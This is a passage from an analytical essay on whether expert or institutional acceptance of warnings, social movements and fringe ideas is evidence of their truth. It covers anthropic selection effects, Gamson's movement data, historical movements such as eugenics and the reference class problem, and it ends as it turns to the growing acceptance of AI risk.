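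The narrow Y2K warning, that many programs would mishandle the date, was true. Engineers could confirm it by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and watching it fail. Some faults escaped repair. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. No evidence comparable to the ozone measurements supports the broad warning, that power supplies and banking would collapse. A historian should leave it undecided, or call it false if the poorly prepared countries seem a fair comparison.

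### A record without extinctions

Anyone who reviews past warnings of human extinction will find that none came true, because a correct one would have left nobody to review it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, analyse this as an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can only observe histories they could have survived.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. A catastrophe strikes 200 of them, kills everyone on 180 and leaves survivors on 20 (all assumed). Historians remain on 820 planets, and on 20 of these they find the catastrophe in their records. They would put its frequency at about 2.4%, when it is really 20% (calculated). More generally, if the catastrophe has probability *P* and kills everyone with probability *Q*, then

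**apparent frequency = *P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*)**

As *Q* approaches 1, the apparent frequency falls to zero for any *P* below 1. A warning of extinction that came true has a recording probability of zero, whether or not experts accepted it.

The length of a list of failed extinction warnings is therefore poor evidence that the next warning will fail, and no evidence that it is true. The selection effect removes one argument for a low risk, so the probability has to be estimated from the remaining evidence.

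People disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence that the risk of extinction was low. Suppose the risk per century was either 1% or 50% over the last ten centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten would have been about 90% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, so if survival counts as evidence, it favours the lower risk by a factor of about 900. If we take survival as given, because otherwise nobody would be here to ask, the factor is 1 and survival favours neither. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the view that our survival biases the historical record in this way. The disagreement matters most for old hazards such as asteroids, because ten safe centuries are weak evidence about a technology that did not exist in any of them, however one treats survival.

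The record is still informative about disasters that leave survivors. If a hazard would usually kill thousands of people several times before it killed everyone, a history without those smaller disasters is a reason to think the hazard is less likely. Researchers can also use evidence that would exist whether or not humans had survived. Craters on the Moon, for instance, help them estimate how often large objects have hit the Earth.

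### Health alarms and predictions of the end of the world

Lawless counted alarms about technology from a list drawn up before anyone knew which were right. Nobody seems to have done the same for predictions of the end of the world. Existing lists, such as Wikipedia's list of dates predicted for apocalyptic events, are compiled from failed predictions. Two well-known entries are William Miller's prediction for 1844 and Harold Camping's for 2011, and both dates passed without the world ending.

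Even a proper cohort of apocalyptic predictions would contain no true ones, because nobody would be left to compile it if one had come true. Its success rate therefore can't show that the people who predicted the end of the world were less reliable than those who gave other warnings. This holds even though the gap between 18 true health alarms out of 31, which Mazur found, and 0 true apocalyptic predictions out of a list of 100 looks like overwhelming statistical evidence that the two belong in different classes.

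It seems better to classify warnings by the kind of evidence behind them and how people could test them than by the size of the disaster they predicted. Health alarms usually named a substance and an effect, so toxicologists could look for the effect with some chance of finding it. Miller and Camping worked out their dates for the end of the world from the Bible. Some other warnings about the end of the world were more like health alarms. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. If the danger had been real, they could have discovered it this way before the test.

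The effect of pooling the two kinds anyway is easy to misjudge. Suppose we add 400 failed predictions of the end of the world, which no expert or government accepted, to the 100 warnings from the example above, of which governments heeded 30 true ones and 15 false ones.

| | 100 warnings | With 400 failed predictions added |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (calculated) | 40% | 8% |
| *a* (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
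| *b* (calculated) | 25% | 3.3% |
| Likelihood ratio (calculated) | 3 | 23 |
| Share of accepted warnings that are true (calculated) | 67% | 67% |

The added failures lower the base rate, but they also raise the likelihood ratio by exactly enough to compensate, because experts rejected them. Someone who combined the pooled list's base rate of 8% with the original warnings' ratio of 3 would wrongly give an accepted warning only a 21% chance of being true (calculated). People who cite failed doomsdays against the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe may be making this mistake. Only false warnings that experts accepted can lower the share of accepted warnings that are true.

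## Does the success of a social movement tell anything about its claims?

Some of the warnings that Mazur judged came from citizen campaigners, who usually wanted to change a law or a company's conduct as well as inform people. Sociologists have counted how often groups like theirs succeed. The best-known count includes groups that failed, whereas the medical audits left out rejected ideas. But unlike the audits, the count doesn't include verdicts on whether the claims were true.

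### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

Few studies look beyond a single movement (Amenta, 2009), and a researcher who picks just one is likely to pick one that people remember. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson instead drew 53 groups at random from the hundreds of movement organisations active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, according to *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005). Failed groups therefore had a fair chance of selection, provided they had left enough of a record for historians to find.

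Gamson called them challenging groups. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, gives his two measures of success:

- acceptance, which means that a group's antagonists came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests;
- new advantages, which means that the people the group wanted to help made gains during the challenge or its aftermath.

Together they produce four outcomes, which Gamson named.

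| Groups (measured) | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response: 20 | Co-optation: 5 |
| Not accepted | Pre-emption: 6 | Collapse: 22 |

So 26 of the 53 groups (49%) won new advantages and 25 (47%) gained acceptance (both calculated).

Gamson's "acceptance" applies to a group, not to its claims. An employer can recognise a union without believing anything it says about working conditions. Goldstone (2004) points out that Gamson counted entry into ordinary politics as a success even for a group that achieved none of its policy goals.

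Winning new advantages for its supporters doesn't show that a movement's claims were believed either. From 1934 the Townsend Movement demanded $200 a month for Americans aged 60 or over, paid for by a sales tax. Congress never adopted the plan, but the movement influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, according to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*. Its founder, Francis Townsend, also claimed that the payments would end the Depression, because pensioners would have to spend the money within a month. Congress could provide pensions without accepting that claim.

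Gamson did not record whether the groups' claims were true, so his sample gives only an overall success rate, which mixes *a* and *b*. If half of the groups made true claims, the success rate of 49% would be the average of *a* and *b*, and many pairs of values have that average.

| *a* (assumed) | *b* (calculated) | Likelihood ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 4.4 |
| 49% | 49% | 1 |
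| 18% | 80% | 0.23 |

A movement's success is moderate evidence for its claims in the first row and evidence against them in the last, and Gamson's data are consistent with both rows.

### What predicted success

Gamson found that groups did better if they had a single demand, offered benefits that only members could get, and were centralised, bureaucratic and free of internal splits. Groups that used violence also succeeded more often, while groups that suffered violence succeeded less often. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents usually failed. For example, according to Fuller, unions seeking concessions from employers had some success, while early labour groups that wanted workers to take over the companies had none.

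Critics complained that Gamson compared one factor at a time, that trade unions made up a large part of the sample, and that one group's fate could depend on another's. Gamson had printed the data, so the critics could test these objections. Steedly and Foley (1979) analysed many factors together and found that success depended most on whether a group was trying to displace its opponents, then on how many allies it had and whether it split. Frey and colleagues (1992) tried three versions of the sample and again found that groups were more likely to fail if they split or tried to displace their opponents.

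Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in 1980 and, contrary to Gamson, found that organisation and tactics had no effect on whether groups succeeded, and that groups tended to succeed during broad national crises. If that is right, a group's success mostly reflects when it was active.

Mirowsky and Ross (1981) found that factors under the protesters' control mattered more to success than outside support or the situation, and that beliefs and goals mattered most. Gamson's data do not show which beliefs were true, so this finding is not evidence that true beliefs win. Cress and Snow's 2000 study of homeless people's organisations has the same gap. Fuller reports that all the successful organisations had stated clearly what the problem was, what caused it and what would fix it, but a clear diagnosis can still be wrong.

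All of these groups had already organised. *Movement Emergence and Success* describes a study of 20 communities that faced proposals for risky energy projects, whether or not they had organised. Only one produced a movement, and that community accounted for 24 of the 28 protests in the study. The researchers chose the communities because they faced objective risks, so the other 19 may also have had good reasons to protest. If so, a true grievance was usually not enough to start a movement, let alone make one succeed.

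### Factual claims and moral claims

Movements usually combine claims about how the world is with claims about what people ought to do. Eugenicists said that parents passed mental disability on to their children, and that the state should therefore sterilise people who had it. The first is a factual claim that geneticists can test. The second also needs the moral premise that the state may stop someone from having children for the sake of later generations, so a person could believe the first and still find the second abhorrent.

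A moral claim can also survive the failure of a factual argument for it. An abolitionist who was wrong about the profits of free labour would have lost one argument against slavery, but could still have been right that slavery was unjust. The historian should therefore record the two kinds of claim separately, and compare success only with the factual ones when looking for a likelihood ratio that evidence can settle. (AI risk, which has campaigners as well as researchers behind it, is a factual claim in this sense, although many of the campaigners' demands are partly moral.)

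### Abolitionism, temperance, eugenics and the ritual-abuse panic

Four well-known movements show how mixed the factual claims of a single movement can be.

| Movement | What institutions did | Factual claim that held up | Factual claim that failed or is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionism | Britain ended slavery in most of its empire from 1834, and the United States did so in 1865 | Slaveholders routinely used violence | Free workers would outproduce enslaved ones |
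| Temperance | The United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933 | Heavy drinking causes disease | Prohibition would empty the prisons |
| Eugenics | About 30 American states passed sterilisation laws | Heredity influences some mental traits | Sterilisation would soon eliminate "feeble-mindedness" |
| Ritual-abuse panic | Police, social workers and prosecutors acted on the allegations | Child sexual abuse was more common than many officials had believed | Organised satanic cults were abusing and killing children |

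Abolitionists had strong evidence for the violence of slavery. Theodore Weld's *American Slavery As It Is* (1839) drew heavily on Southern newspapers, including advertisements in which owners identified runaways by their scars. The evidence for the abolitionists' economic claim is weaker. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own land. Economic historians still argue about how productive U.S. slave plantations were.

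Temperance campaigners were right about heavy drinking but wrong to expect that Prohibition would empty the prisons, since it overcrowded the federal ones. Views on light drinking have changed more than once. Temperance textbooks called alcohol a poison even in small amounts, but many doctors later believed that a daily glass protected the heart. In 2023 the World Health Organization stated that no level of drinking is safe.

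The central claim of eugenics failed on its own terms. Suppose that feeble-mindedness really were a single recessive trait, which a child has only after inheriting the gene from both parents. Most copies of the gene would then be in healthy carriers, whom sterilisation would miss. If *q* is the gene's frequency at the start and the state sterilises everyone with the trait, the frequency after *n* generations is

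***q* / (1 + *nq*)**

Reducing a trait from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 10,000 means reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.01, which takes 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years (calculated). The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. Ten years later, in *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one, and American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people in all.

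The ritual-abuse claims collapsed faster. Prosecutors in California spent seven years on the McMartin preschool case, which began in 1983, and won no convictions. Courts elsewhere convicted people but later overturned many of the verdicts. In 1992 Kenneth Lanning of the FBI reported that investigators had found no corroboration for organised satanic murders. In 1994 the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine reviewed 84 alleged cases for the British government. She found that abusers had used rituals in three, but she found no evidence of satanism in any.

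Each movement won something, and each made both true and false factual claims, so judging a movement as a whole is little help in judging any one of its claims. A historian also can't calculate *a* or *b* from four cases that all achieved some acceptance, especially when the cases are famous.

Whether eugenics belongs in the comparison depends on the definition of a social movement. Amenta (2010) leaves out politically active groups of business people or professionals, such as the American Medical Association, because the people they represent have political power. Professors and doctors led the eugenics movement, and therapists and prosecutors did much to spread the ritual-abuse allegations. This definition might exclude both cases, and movements would then look more reliable only because two of the worst failures were not counted as movements.

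### Does being right help a movement to win?

The argument for a likelihood ratio close to 1 is that organisation, tactics and political opportunity decide which movements win. If movements with false premises have these advantages as often as movements with true ones, then *a* equals *b*. Even abolitionism fits this account. In *Challenging Authority*, Piven treats it as a case of disruptive protest combined with electoral politics, which could also help a movement that was wrong.

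A movement's success may depend more on how many people take part than on the reasons it gives. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan are known for the rule that a movement succeeds once it actively involves 3.5% of the population, whatever its members believe. According to Resilience's *What determines the success of movements today?* (2023), critics have contested the rule, and Chenoweth regards it as a description of the past rather than a prediction.

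A movement can also get credit for changes that outside conditions caused. American attitudes to gender changed during the feminist movement of the 1970s, but Fuller notes that women's growing share of paid work may have contributed.

The weak step is the assumption that movements with true premises and those with false ones are equally well organised. True claims might make it easier to recruit allies or avoid splits. Suppose that 60% of movements with true premises are well organised, compared with 40% of those with false ones, and that 70% of well-organised movements succeed, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 54% of movements with true premises succeed (*a*), compared with 46% of those with false ones (*b*), and the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. Success would be strong evidence only if truth improved organisation much more than this or helped in some other way.

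A movement's success could be evidence for its claims if those claims have survived attack. Opponents have every reason to look for errors, and a longer fight gives them more chances to find some. Defence lawyers looked for such errors in the ritual-abuse trials. Nissen and colleagues made a similar point when they excluded smoking and climate change from their model because well-funded opponents had searched for mistakes.

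But this works only if the opponents can fight back. The lawyer for Carrie Buck, the young woman in *Buck v. Bell*, called no witnesses and had once sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her. Any court could have used Punnett's arithmetic, but nobody with enough power had a reason to use it. So success is probably better evidence when a movement's claims threatened a rich industry than when they threatened poor and isolated people.

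Opponents may also find an error in a movement's claims only after the movement has won. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) uses the 1995 Brent Spar campaign as an example of a quick victory. Shell planned to sink the disused oil installation, Greenpeace called for a boycott, and Shell abandoned the plan within weeks. During the campaign, Greenpeace claimed that about 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board. It apologised for a measurement error that September, but Shell did not return to its original plan.

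If people usually discover false premises after a movement wins, lasting acceptance should be better evidence than recent success. Suppose that 50 of 100 movements with true premises win, and so do 50 of 100 with false ones, so the likelihood ratio for winning is 1. If institutions later reverse 5 of the first group's victories and 30 of the second's, the ratio for victories that last is 45/20, or 2.25. The ritual-abuse panic fits this pattern, but Prohibition fits it less well, because Congress and the states repealed it partly to raise tax revenue and create jobs in the Depression.

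Existing research does not settle whether a movement's success is evidence that its claims are true. *The Efficacy Of Protest* compares four campaigns by one animal rights group in Seattle. They had similar tactics, organisation and political context but unequal success, so something else must have made a difference. The study considers culture and identity, and the truth of the campaigns' claims is another possible explanation. In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, Burstein sampled policy proposals from the 101st Congress (1989–1991) instead of organisations, and found that interest groups had surprisingly little reach. That weakens the case for organisation as the main cause of success, but it doesn't show that legislators responded to evidence.

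To decide between the two accounts, a researcher would need a sample like Gamson's and a record of each group's main factual claims at the start. Judges who did not know the outcomes would assess whether the claims were true. The researcher would then compare the success of groups with true and false claims, both across the whole sample and among groups with similar organisation, tactics and opportunities. The whole-sample comparison matters because true claims may help a group succeed by helping it organise, and comparing only similarly organised groups would hide that effect. If conflict exposes false premises, the gap between *a* and *b* should also widen after trials, hearings or scientific reviews, and should be largest where opponents were strong.

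Fifty-three groups would be too few to show whether a movement's success is evidence for its claims. If 16 of 27 groups with true claims succeeded and 10 of 26 with false claims did, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.5, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 2.7. That range includes 1, which would mean success is not evidence either way. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 40% one would take about 100 groups of each kind (all figures calculated).

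### Who judges the moral claims?

A historian can check Punnett's arithmetic whichever side won, but has no comparable way to check the claim that slavery is wrong. The people who now judge that claim grew up with laws, schools and families that the abolitionists' victory helped to shape. Had the slaveholders won for good, their descendants might have reached the opposite verdict with equal confidence. When the verdict depends on acceptance in this way, the likelihood ratio is infinite whatever the movement believed.

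Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, the likelihood ratio for moral claims has a definite value, even if it is hard to estimate. They can reply that learning a belief from society does not make it unreliable, since people also learn arithmetic at school. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that societies with very different histories have moved towards liberal values, including opposition to slavery, and that moral truth explains this better than chance. A critic can answer that powerful countries spread those values, in which case the societies did not adopt them independently.

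Sceptics doubt that a movement's success has any connection with moral truth. Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), argues that if natural selection shaped our values without regard to moral truth, any match between the two would be a coincidence. One can say the same of values shaped by elections and wars. J. L. Mackie went further in *Ethics* (1977), arguing that ordinary moral claims are all false because they assume objective values that do not exist. If so, *a* is undefined, because there are no true moral claims to count. If instead, as relativists hold, a claim is true for a society whenever that society accepts it, then acceptance guarantees truth and the ratio is infinite by definition.

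A historian can avoid some of this dispute by using a standard that the losing side accepted at the time. Many American defenders of slavery said that it was good for the enslaved, so part of their case rested on a factual claim. The advertisements that owners printed for runaways were evidence against that claim, and would have been even if the owners had won.

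## Which reference class should count when several fit?

The eugenicists' claim that hereditary feeble-mindedness threatened the nation was a scientific hypothesis, a warning of harm and the premise of a social movement. Someone judging it in 1920 by the record of similar ideas could have used any of these three classes, and each might have given a different base rate and likelihood ratio. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't show which class to use.

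A University of Kent blog post gives the example of someone who wants to know the chance that their house will burn down in the next year. Figures for all British houses, for brick houses, and for brick houses in London with blue front doors could all be accurate and still differ.

### Hájek's argument that the problem is general

Philosophers usually discuss the problem as a difficulty for frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within a class. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of the other main interpretations of probability have it too:

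- The classical interpretation divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of equally likely ones, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.
- The logical interpretation measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so the answer depends on which evidence one includes.
- The propensity interpretation measures the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so the answer depends on which features count as part of the set-up.
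- Subjectivism treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, so any rule that ties beliefs to frequencies must specify which frequencies.

A subjectivist can avoid the problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But a person could then be 99% sure of any fringe idea without any evidence for it. Hájek calls interpretations like this "no-theory" theories, because they don't explain why probability should guide anyone's decisions. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) makes a similar objection to the proposal that doctors treat an individual patient's probabilities as degrees of belief. The doctor would still have to decide which objective considerations those beliefs should follow.

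Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional. A house then has one probability of burning down given that it is British and another given that it is brick, and the two don't contradict each other. But he concedes that this leaves open which one the owner should rely on.

### Reichenbach's narrowest class

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". His rule works well for the 1,000 invented ideas. If an accepted idea had published data behind it when experts dismissed it, the 62% for ideas with data is a better estimate than the 50% for all accepted ideas.

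Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that one should not narrow a class by irrelevant features. He discusses a court that was sentencing Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian who smuggled heroin through New York's Kennedy Airport. The court had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips, and it used the average for Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody had reason to think this job affected how much heroin he carried. Franklin's ideal class contains the cases that share with the case in question every feature known to correlate with the outcome.

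The ideal class is often too small to use. In another of Franklin's examples, 18 of 20 cars on a surveillance video went through a red light. That is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97% (calculated for this report). Because so few fringe ideas are true, a historian following Reichenbach's rule would usually have to fall back on a much broader class.

The rule also gives no answer when a case belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. Franklin quotes a puzzle in which 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. He considers it unsolved. According to Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Reichenbach advised concluding nothing until someone had collected data on the overlap.

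Thorn thinks one can often do better. If the shares in the two classes are *r*₁ and *r*₂, he estimates the share in the overlap as

***r*₁*r*₂ / [*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)]**

In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. 60% of residents with south-facing apartments own cars, and 40% of residents on the third floor do. The formula gives Robert a 50% chance of owning a car. It also gives Jones a 50% chance of being a millionaire.

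These answers are reasonable if we know nothing else, but the formula treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which is too high for fringe ideas. Suppose 10% of the ideas in each of two classes are true. The formula gives an idea in both classes a 1.2% chance of being true. But if only 5% of all fringe ideas are true, belonging to either class makes an idea more likely to be true, and treating the two memberships as independent evidence gives an idea in both a 19% chance.

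### Cheng's test of predictive fit

In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) starts with a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the exposure doubled her risk. Her lawyers may compare her with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, while the defence may point out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. A class defined by everything about her would contain only her. Jurors could reject an implausible class by intuition, but Cheng expects lawyers to offer only plausible ones.

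His solution is to treat each proposed class as a statistical model. A class that is too broad leaves out useful information, and one that is too narrow mistakes chance variation for a pattern. Statisticians have criteria for balancing the two errors, such as Akaike's information criterion:

**AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L***

Here *k* is the number of rates the model estimates from the data, and *L* is the probability of the observed data at those rates. A lower score is better, so each additional rate must improve the fit enough to outweigh its penalty of 2.

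The next table applies the criterion to the base rate of the 1,000 invented ideas. The last row splits them by whether their authors first published on an odd or even day of the month.

| Division | True ideas (assumed) | AIC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 1,000 | 198.1 |
| With or without published data | 15 of 100 and 5 of 900 | 150.4 |
| Odd or even day | 11 of 500 and 9 of 500 | 199.9 |

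Separating ideas with data from ideas without does much better on the criterion than not dividing them, and dividing them by date does slightly worse. Franklin accepts this approach but doubts that having few rates is valuable in itself. He describes an alternative, cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts each case when that case is left out of the data.

Both methods require a judgment on whether each past idea was true, and they can only rank the divisions someone has proposed. Cheng says ranking them is enough for a court, which only has to decide whose class is better. He admits that nobody knows how to find the best class.

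An advocate can also defeat the criterion by trying many divisions. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* argues that such criteria can't correct for overfitting when people design their models after seeing the data, or consider too many models without good reason. In a large sample, AIC would select a useless division into two about 16% of the time. Someone who tried 20 unrelated useless divisions would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that AIC would select (both figures are calculated).

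### Borrowing from larger classes

Partial pooling combines a narrow class with a broad one. University of Toronto's *Hierarchical models* explains it with a Minnesota county that has only two measurements. The best estimate for that county is a weighted average of its own measurements and the mean for all counties. With 30 measurements, the county's own data would get most of the weight. The overall mean gets more weight when counties are similar, because it is then a better guide to each one.

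A simple version for the false-acceptance rate is

**pooled *b* = (*n* × *b* in the class + *m* × overall *b*) / (*n* + *m*)**

where *n* is the number of false ideas in the class and *m* is the number of cases that the overall rate counts as. The more alike the classes are, the larger *m* is.

Suppose experts accepted 2 of the 4 false ideas in a class, so the class's own *b* is 50%, while the overall *b* is 10%. If *m* is 16, the pooled *b* is 18%. If *a* is 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1 with the class's own *b*, 5 with the overall *b*, and about 2.8 with the pooled *b*. If the classes differed more, so that *m* was 4, the pooled *b* would be 30% and the ratio about 1.7.

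Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, report that models of this kind give more efficient estimates, especially when groups vary little. *Shrinkage and Hierarchical Models* describes a 1975 test in which Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the first 45 at-bats of each of 18 baseball players to predict their batting averages for the rest of the season. Pulling each player's average towards the group's reduced the total squared error by a factor of about 3.5. Pooling improves a set of estimates as a whole, but it can fail to improve the particular estimate somebody needs. It hardly helped with the best hitter, Roberto Clemente, who hit 40% at first and 34.6% afterwards. His pooled estimate, about 29%, was too low by roughly as much as his early average was too high.

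The method also assumes that the classes are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests which will have higher rates. *Hierarchical baseball* warns that treating groups as related can be a strong assumption that needs justification. It is easier to justify for baseball players than for scientific hypotheses, warnings of harm and social movements. Three classes are also too few to show how much classes vary, and someone still has to choose which ones to pool. Including the failed doomsday predictions would lower the estimate of *b* for every other class. The statistician Andrew Gelman acknowledges in *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012) that neither his method nor any other provides guarantees.

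### Many predictions and single cases

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that disagreements about reference classes are easier to settle when people predict many cases at once. Suppose two models fit the record equally well in every class anyone has checked, but one gives each of 1,000 new ideas a 30% chance of being true and the other gives each a 10% chance. Those 1,000 ideas are also a class. If 120 prove true, the first estimate was 18 percentage points too high and the second was 2 points too low. Because the estimates differ by 20 points, at least one must be wrong by 10 points or more, however many ideas prove true.

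Correcting that model for those ideas reduces its average squared error. The error can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of corrections the models must nearly agree on almost all cases. Roth and Tolbert estimate that getting two fairly accurate models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases would take up to about 34,000 observations. Mazur studied only 31 warnings, and Gamson studied 53 groups.

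If two historians disagree only about a single idea, one giving it a 30% chance of being true and the other 10%, even unlimited data would not settle their dispute. They can check only whether the idea was true, and either result is compatible with both estimates.

### The dispute over "reference class tennis"

People who argue about new technology often choose classes that favour their side, like Cheng's lawyers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, calls this "reference class tennis". He used the phrase in a 2012 exchange about Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky had classed advanced AI with software that advises people, such as Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. The economist Robin Hanson had preferred a different class in an earlier debate with Yudkowsky.

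Yudkowsky criticized careless use of the outside view, which is predicting a case from the record of similar cases instead of from its own details. He gave three signs of carelessness: everyone has a different favourite class, the new case differs from the past ones more than they differ from each other, and the speaker uses the class to end the discussion. His ancient example was Socrates, who argued in Plato's *Phaedo* that opposites come from each other, as waking comes from sleep, and that the living must therefore come from the dead. Yudkowsky preferred to ask what would happen if someone built a particular system in a particular way.

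One reader replied that this was another move in the same game, because it put AI in a class of things that people understand best by ignoring the record. Another noticed that Yudkowsky had defined the term so that anyone playing the game must be reasoning badly. Anyone who uses the label must therefore first show that the comparison is bad.

Ignoring the record of similar cases can lead to bad predictions. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average and took more than 55. They would probably have predicted better by looking at how long earlier students took, even though each could have described a thesis unlike any other. People who rely on detailed arguments about new technology could likewise check how often such arguments have been right.

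Yudkowsky is right that a poor match deserves little weight, but differences between cases matter only if they affect the outcome. Someone who rejects every class also still needs *a* and *b*. Anyone who treats acceptance as evidence needs some estimate of how readily experts accept false ideas, and without past cases that estimate is a guess. It seems better to keep several imperfect classes and say how much weight each deserves.

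### One idea in three classes

Suppose an idea fits three classes equally well. The base rate is 5% in each, but experts are strict in the first class, lenient in the second and very lenient in the third. These rates are invented, not estimated from hypotheses, warnings or movements. The table shows what happens to 1,000 ideas from each class.

| Class | *a* and *b* (assumed) | True ideas accepted (calculated) | False ideas accepted (calculated) | Share of accepted ideas that are true (calculated) |
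|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% and 1.02% | 25 | 9.7 | 72% |
| Lenient | 40% and 20% | 20 | 190 | 9.5% |
| Very lenient | 30% and 25% | 15 | 237.5 | 6% |
| All three | | 60 | 437.2 | 12% |

The plain average of 72%, 9.5% and 6% is 29%, but only 12% of the accepted ideas are true. The average is too high because it still gives each class a weight of one third after experts have accepted the idea. Experts accept about 35 of the 1,000 ideas in the strict class, 210 in the lenient class and 253 in the very lenient class. An accepted idea therefore has a 7% chance of coming from the strict class, a 42% chance of coming from the lenient one and a 51% chance of coming from the very lenient one. With these weights, the calculation is

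**0.07 × 72% + 0.42 × 9.5% + 0.51 × 6% ≈ 12%**

Acceptance is itself evidence that the idea belongs to a class where acceptance comes easily. If *w* is a class's weight before acceptance and *p* is its base rate, the general formula is

**probability that the idea is true = sum of *wpa* / sum of *w*[*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]**

where each sum runs over all the classes. A weighted average of the three answers is correct only if the weights already take acceptance into account. Averaging the three likelihood ratios (49, 2 and 1.2) is worse, because it gives 17.4 and a probability of 48% (calculated).

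In the next table, the weights and base rates vary while *a* and *b* stay the same. The values are in the order strict, lenient, very lenient.

| Weights before acceptance (assumed) | Base rates (assumed) | Weighted average (calculated) | Correct mixture (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% in each | 29% | 12% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 5% in each | 14% | 9% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5% in each | 40% | 16% |
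| 80%, 10%, 10% | 5% in each | 59% | 32% |
| Equal | 1% in each | 12% | 2.6% |
| Equal | 20% in each | 50% | 39% |
| Equal | 20%, 5%, 1% | 34% | 22% |
| Equal | 1%, 5%, 20% | 22% | 18% |

If the base rate is 5% and the other classes split the remaining weight equally, the strict class needs a weight of about 93% before an accepted idea is more likely true than false (calculated). The mixture is below the average in every row, but it could be above the average if the classes where ideas were accepted easily also had the largest shares of true ideas among those accepted.

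The calculation assumes that one class's rates apply to the idea and that we don't know which. But ideas that belong to all three classes, like the eugenicists' claim, may have different rates from any of the three. The probability that such an idea is true could lie outside the range from 6% to 72%, just as Texan philosophers could be richer on average than both Texans and philosophers, or poorer than both. Only other ideas that belong to all three classes could show whether it does, and there may be none.

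### Choosing and reporting a class

Historians should choose the classes and their weights before they look up which past ideas proved true. Otherwise, someone who hopes the new idea is true will compare it to continental drift, someone who doesn't will compare it to the ritual-abuse panic, and each will find reasons why the comparison is fair. Historians should also set the weights without counting the new idea's acceptance, because that enters the formula later.

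The past cases should resemble the new one in the features that determine how strongly acceptance depends on truth. A forecaster who thinks that share prices follow roughly a random walk will use similar companies to estimate how far a price may move, but not in which direction. For fringe ideas, the useful features include whether researchers could test the claim, whether journals published failed tests (which greatly changed *b* in Nissen and colleagues' model), and whether opponents were able and motivated to expose mistakes. A cancer scare about a new sweetener is therefore more like an alarm about a pesticide that researchers could test on animals than like a dispute about whether sweeteners make people overeat.

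A report should give each class's answer and weight alongside the mixture. A reader who sees only the 12% figure can't tell that the probability would rise to 72% if the idea belonged to the strict class, but fall only to 9.5% or 6% if it belonged to one of the others. It would then be most useful to investigate how often experts in that field accept false ideas. The choice of class matters little for a decision that would be the same at 6% and at 72%, such as whether to spend an afternoon reading the evidence.

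## How much should the growing acceptance of AI risk change an estimate?

AI risk, the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, has moved partway from the fringe to acceptance. In the mid-2010s it was hard to say whose acceptance would count. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, made AI safety a priority. Holden Karnofsky, who led that decision, concluded that no field was yet "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He had changed his mind after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released an open letter and Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*.

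### What experts have accepted

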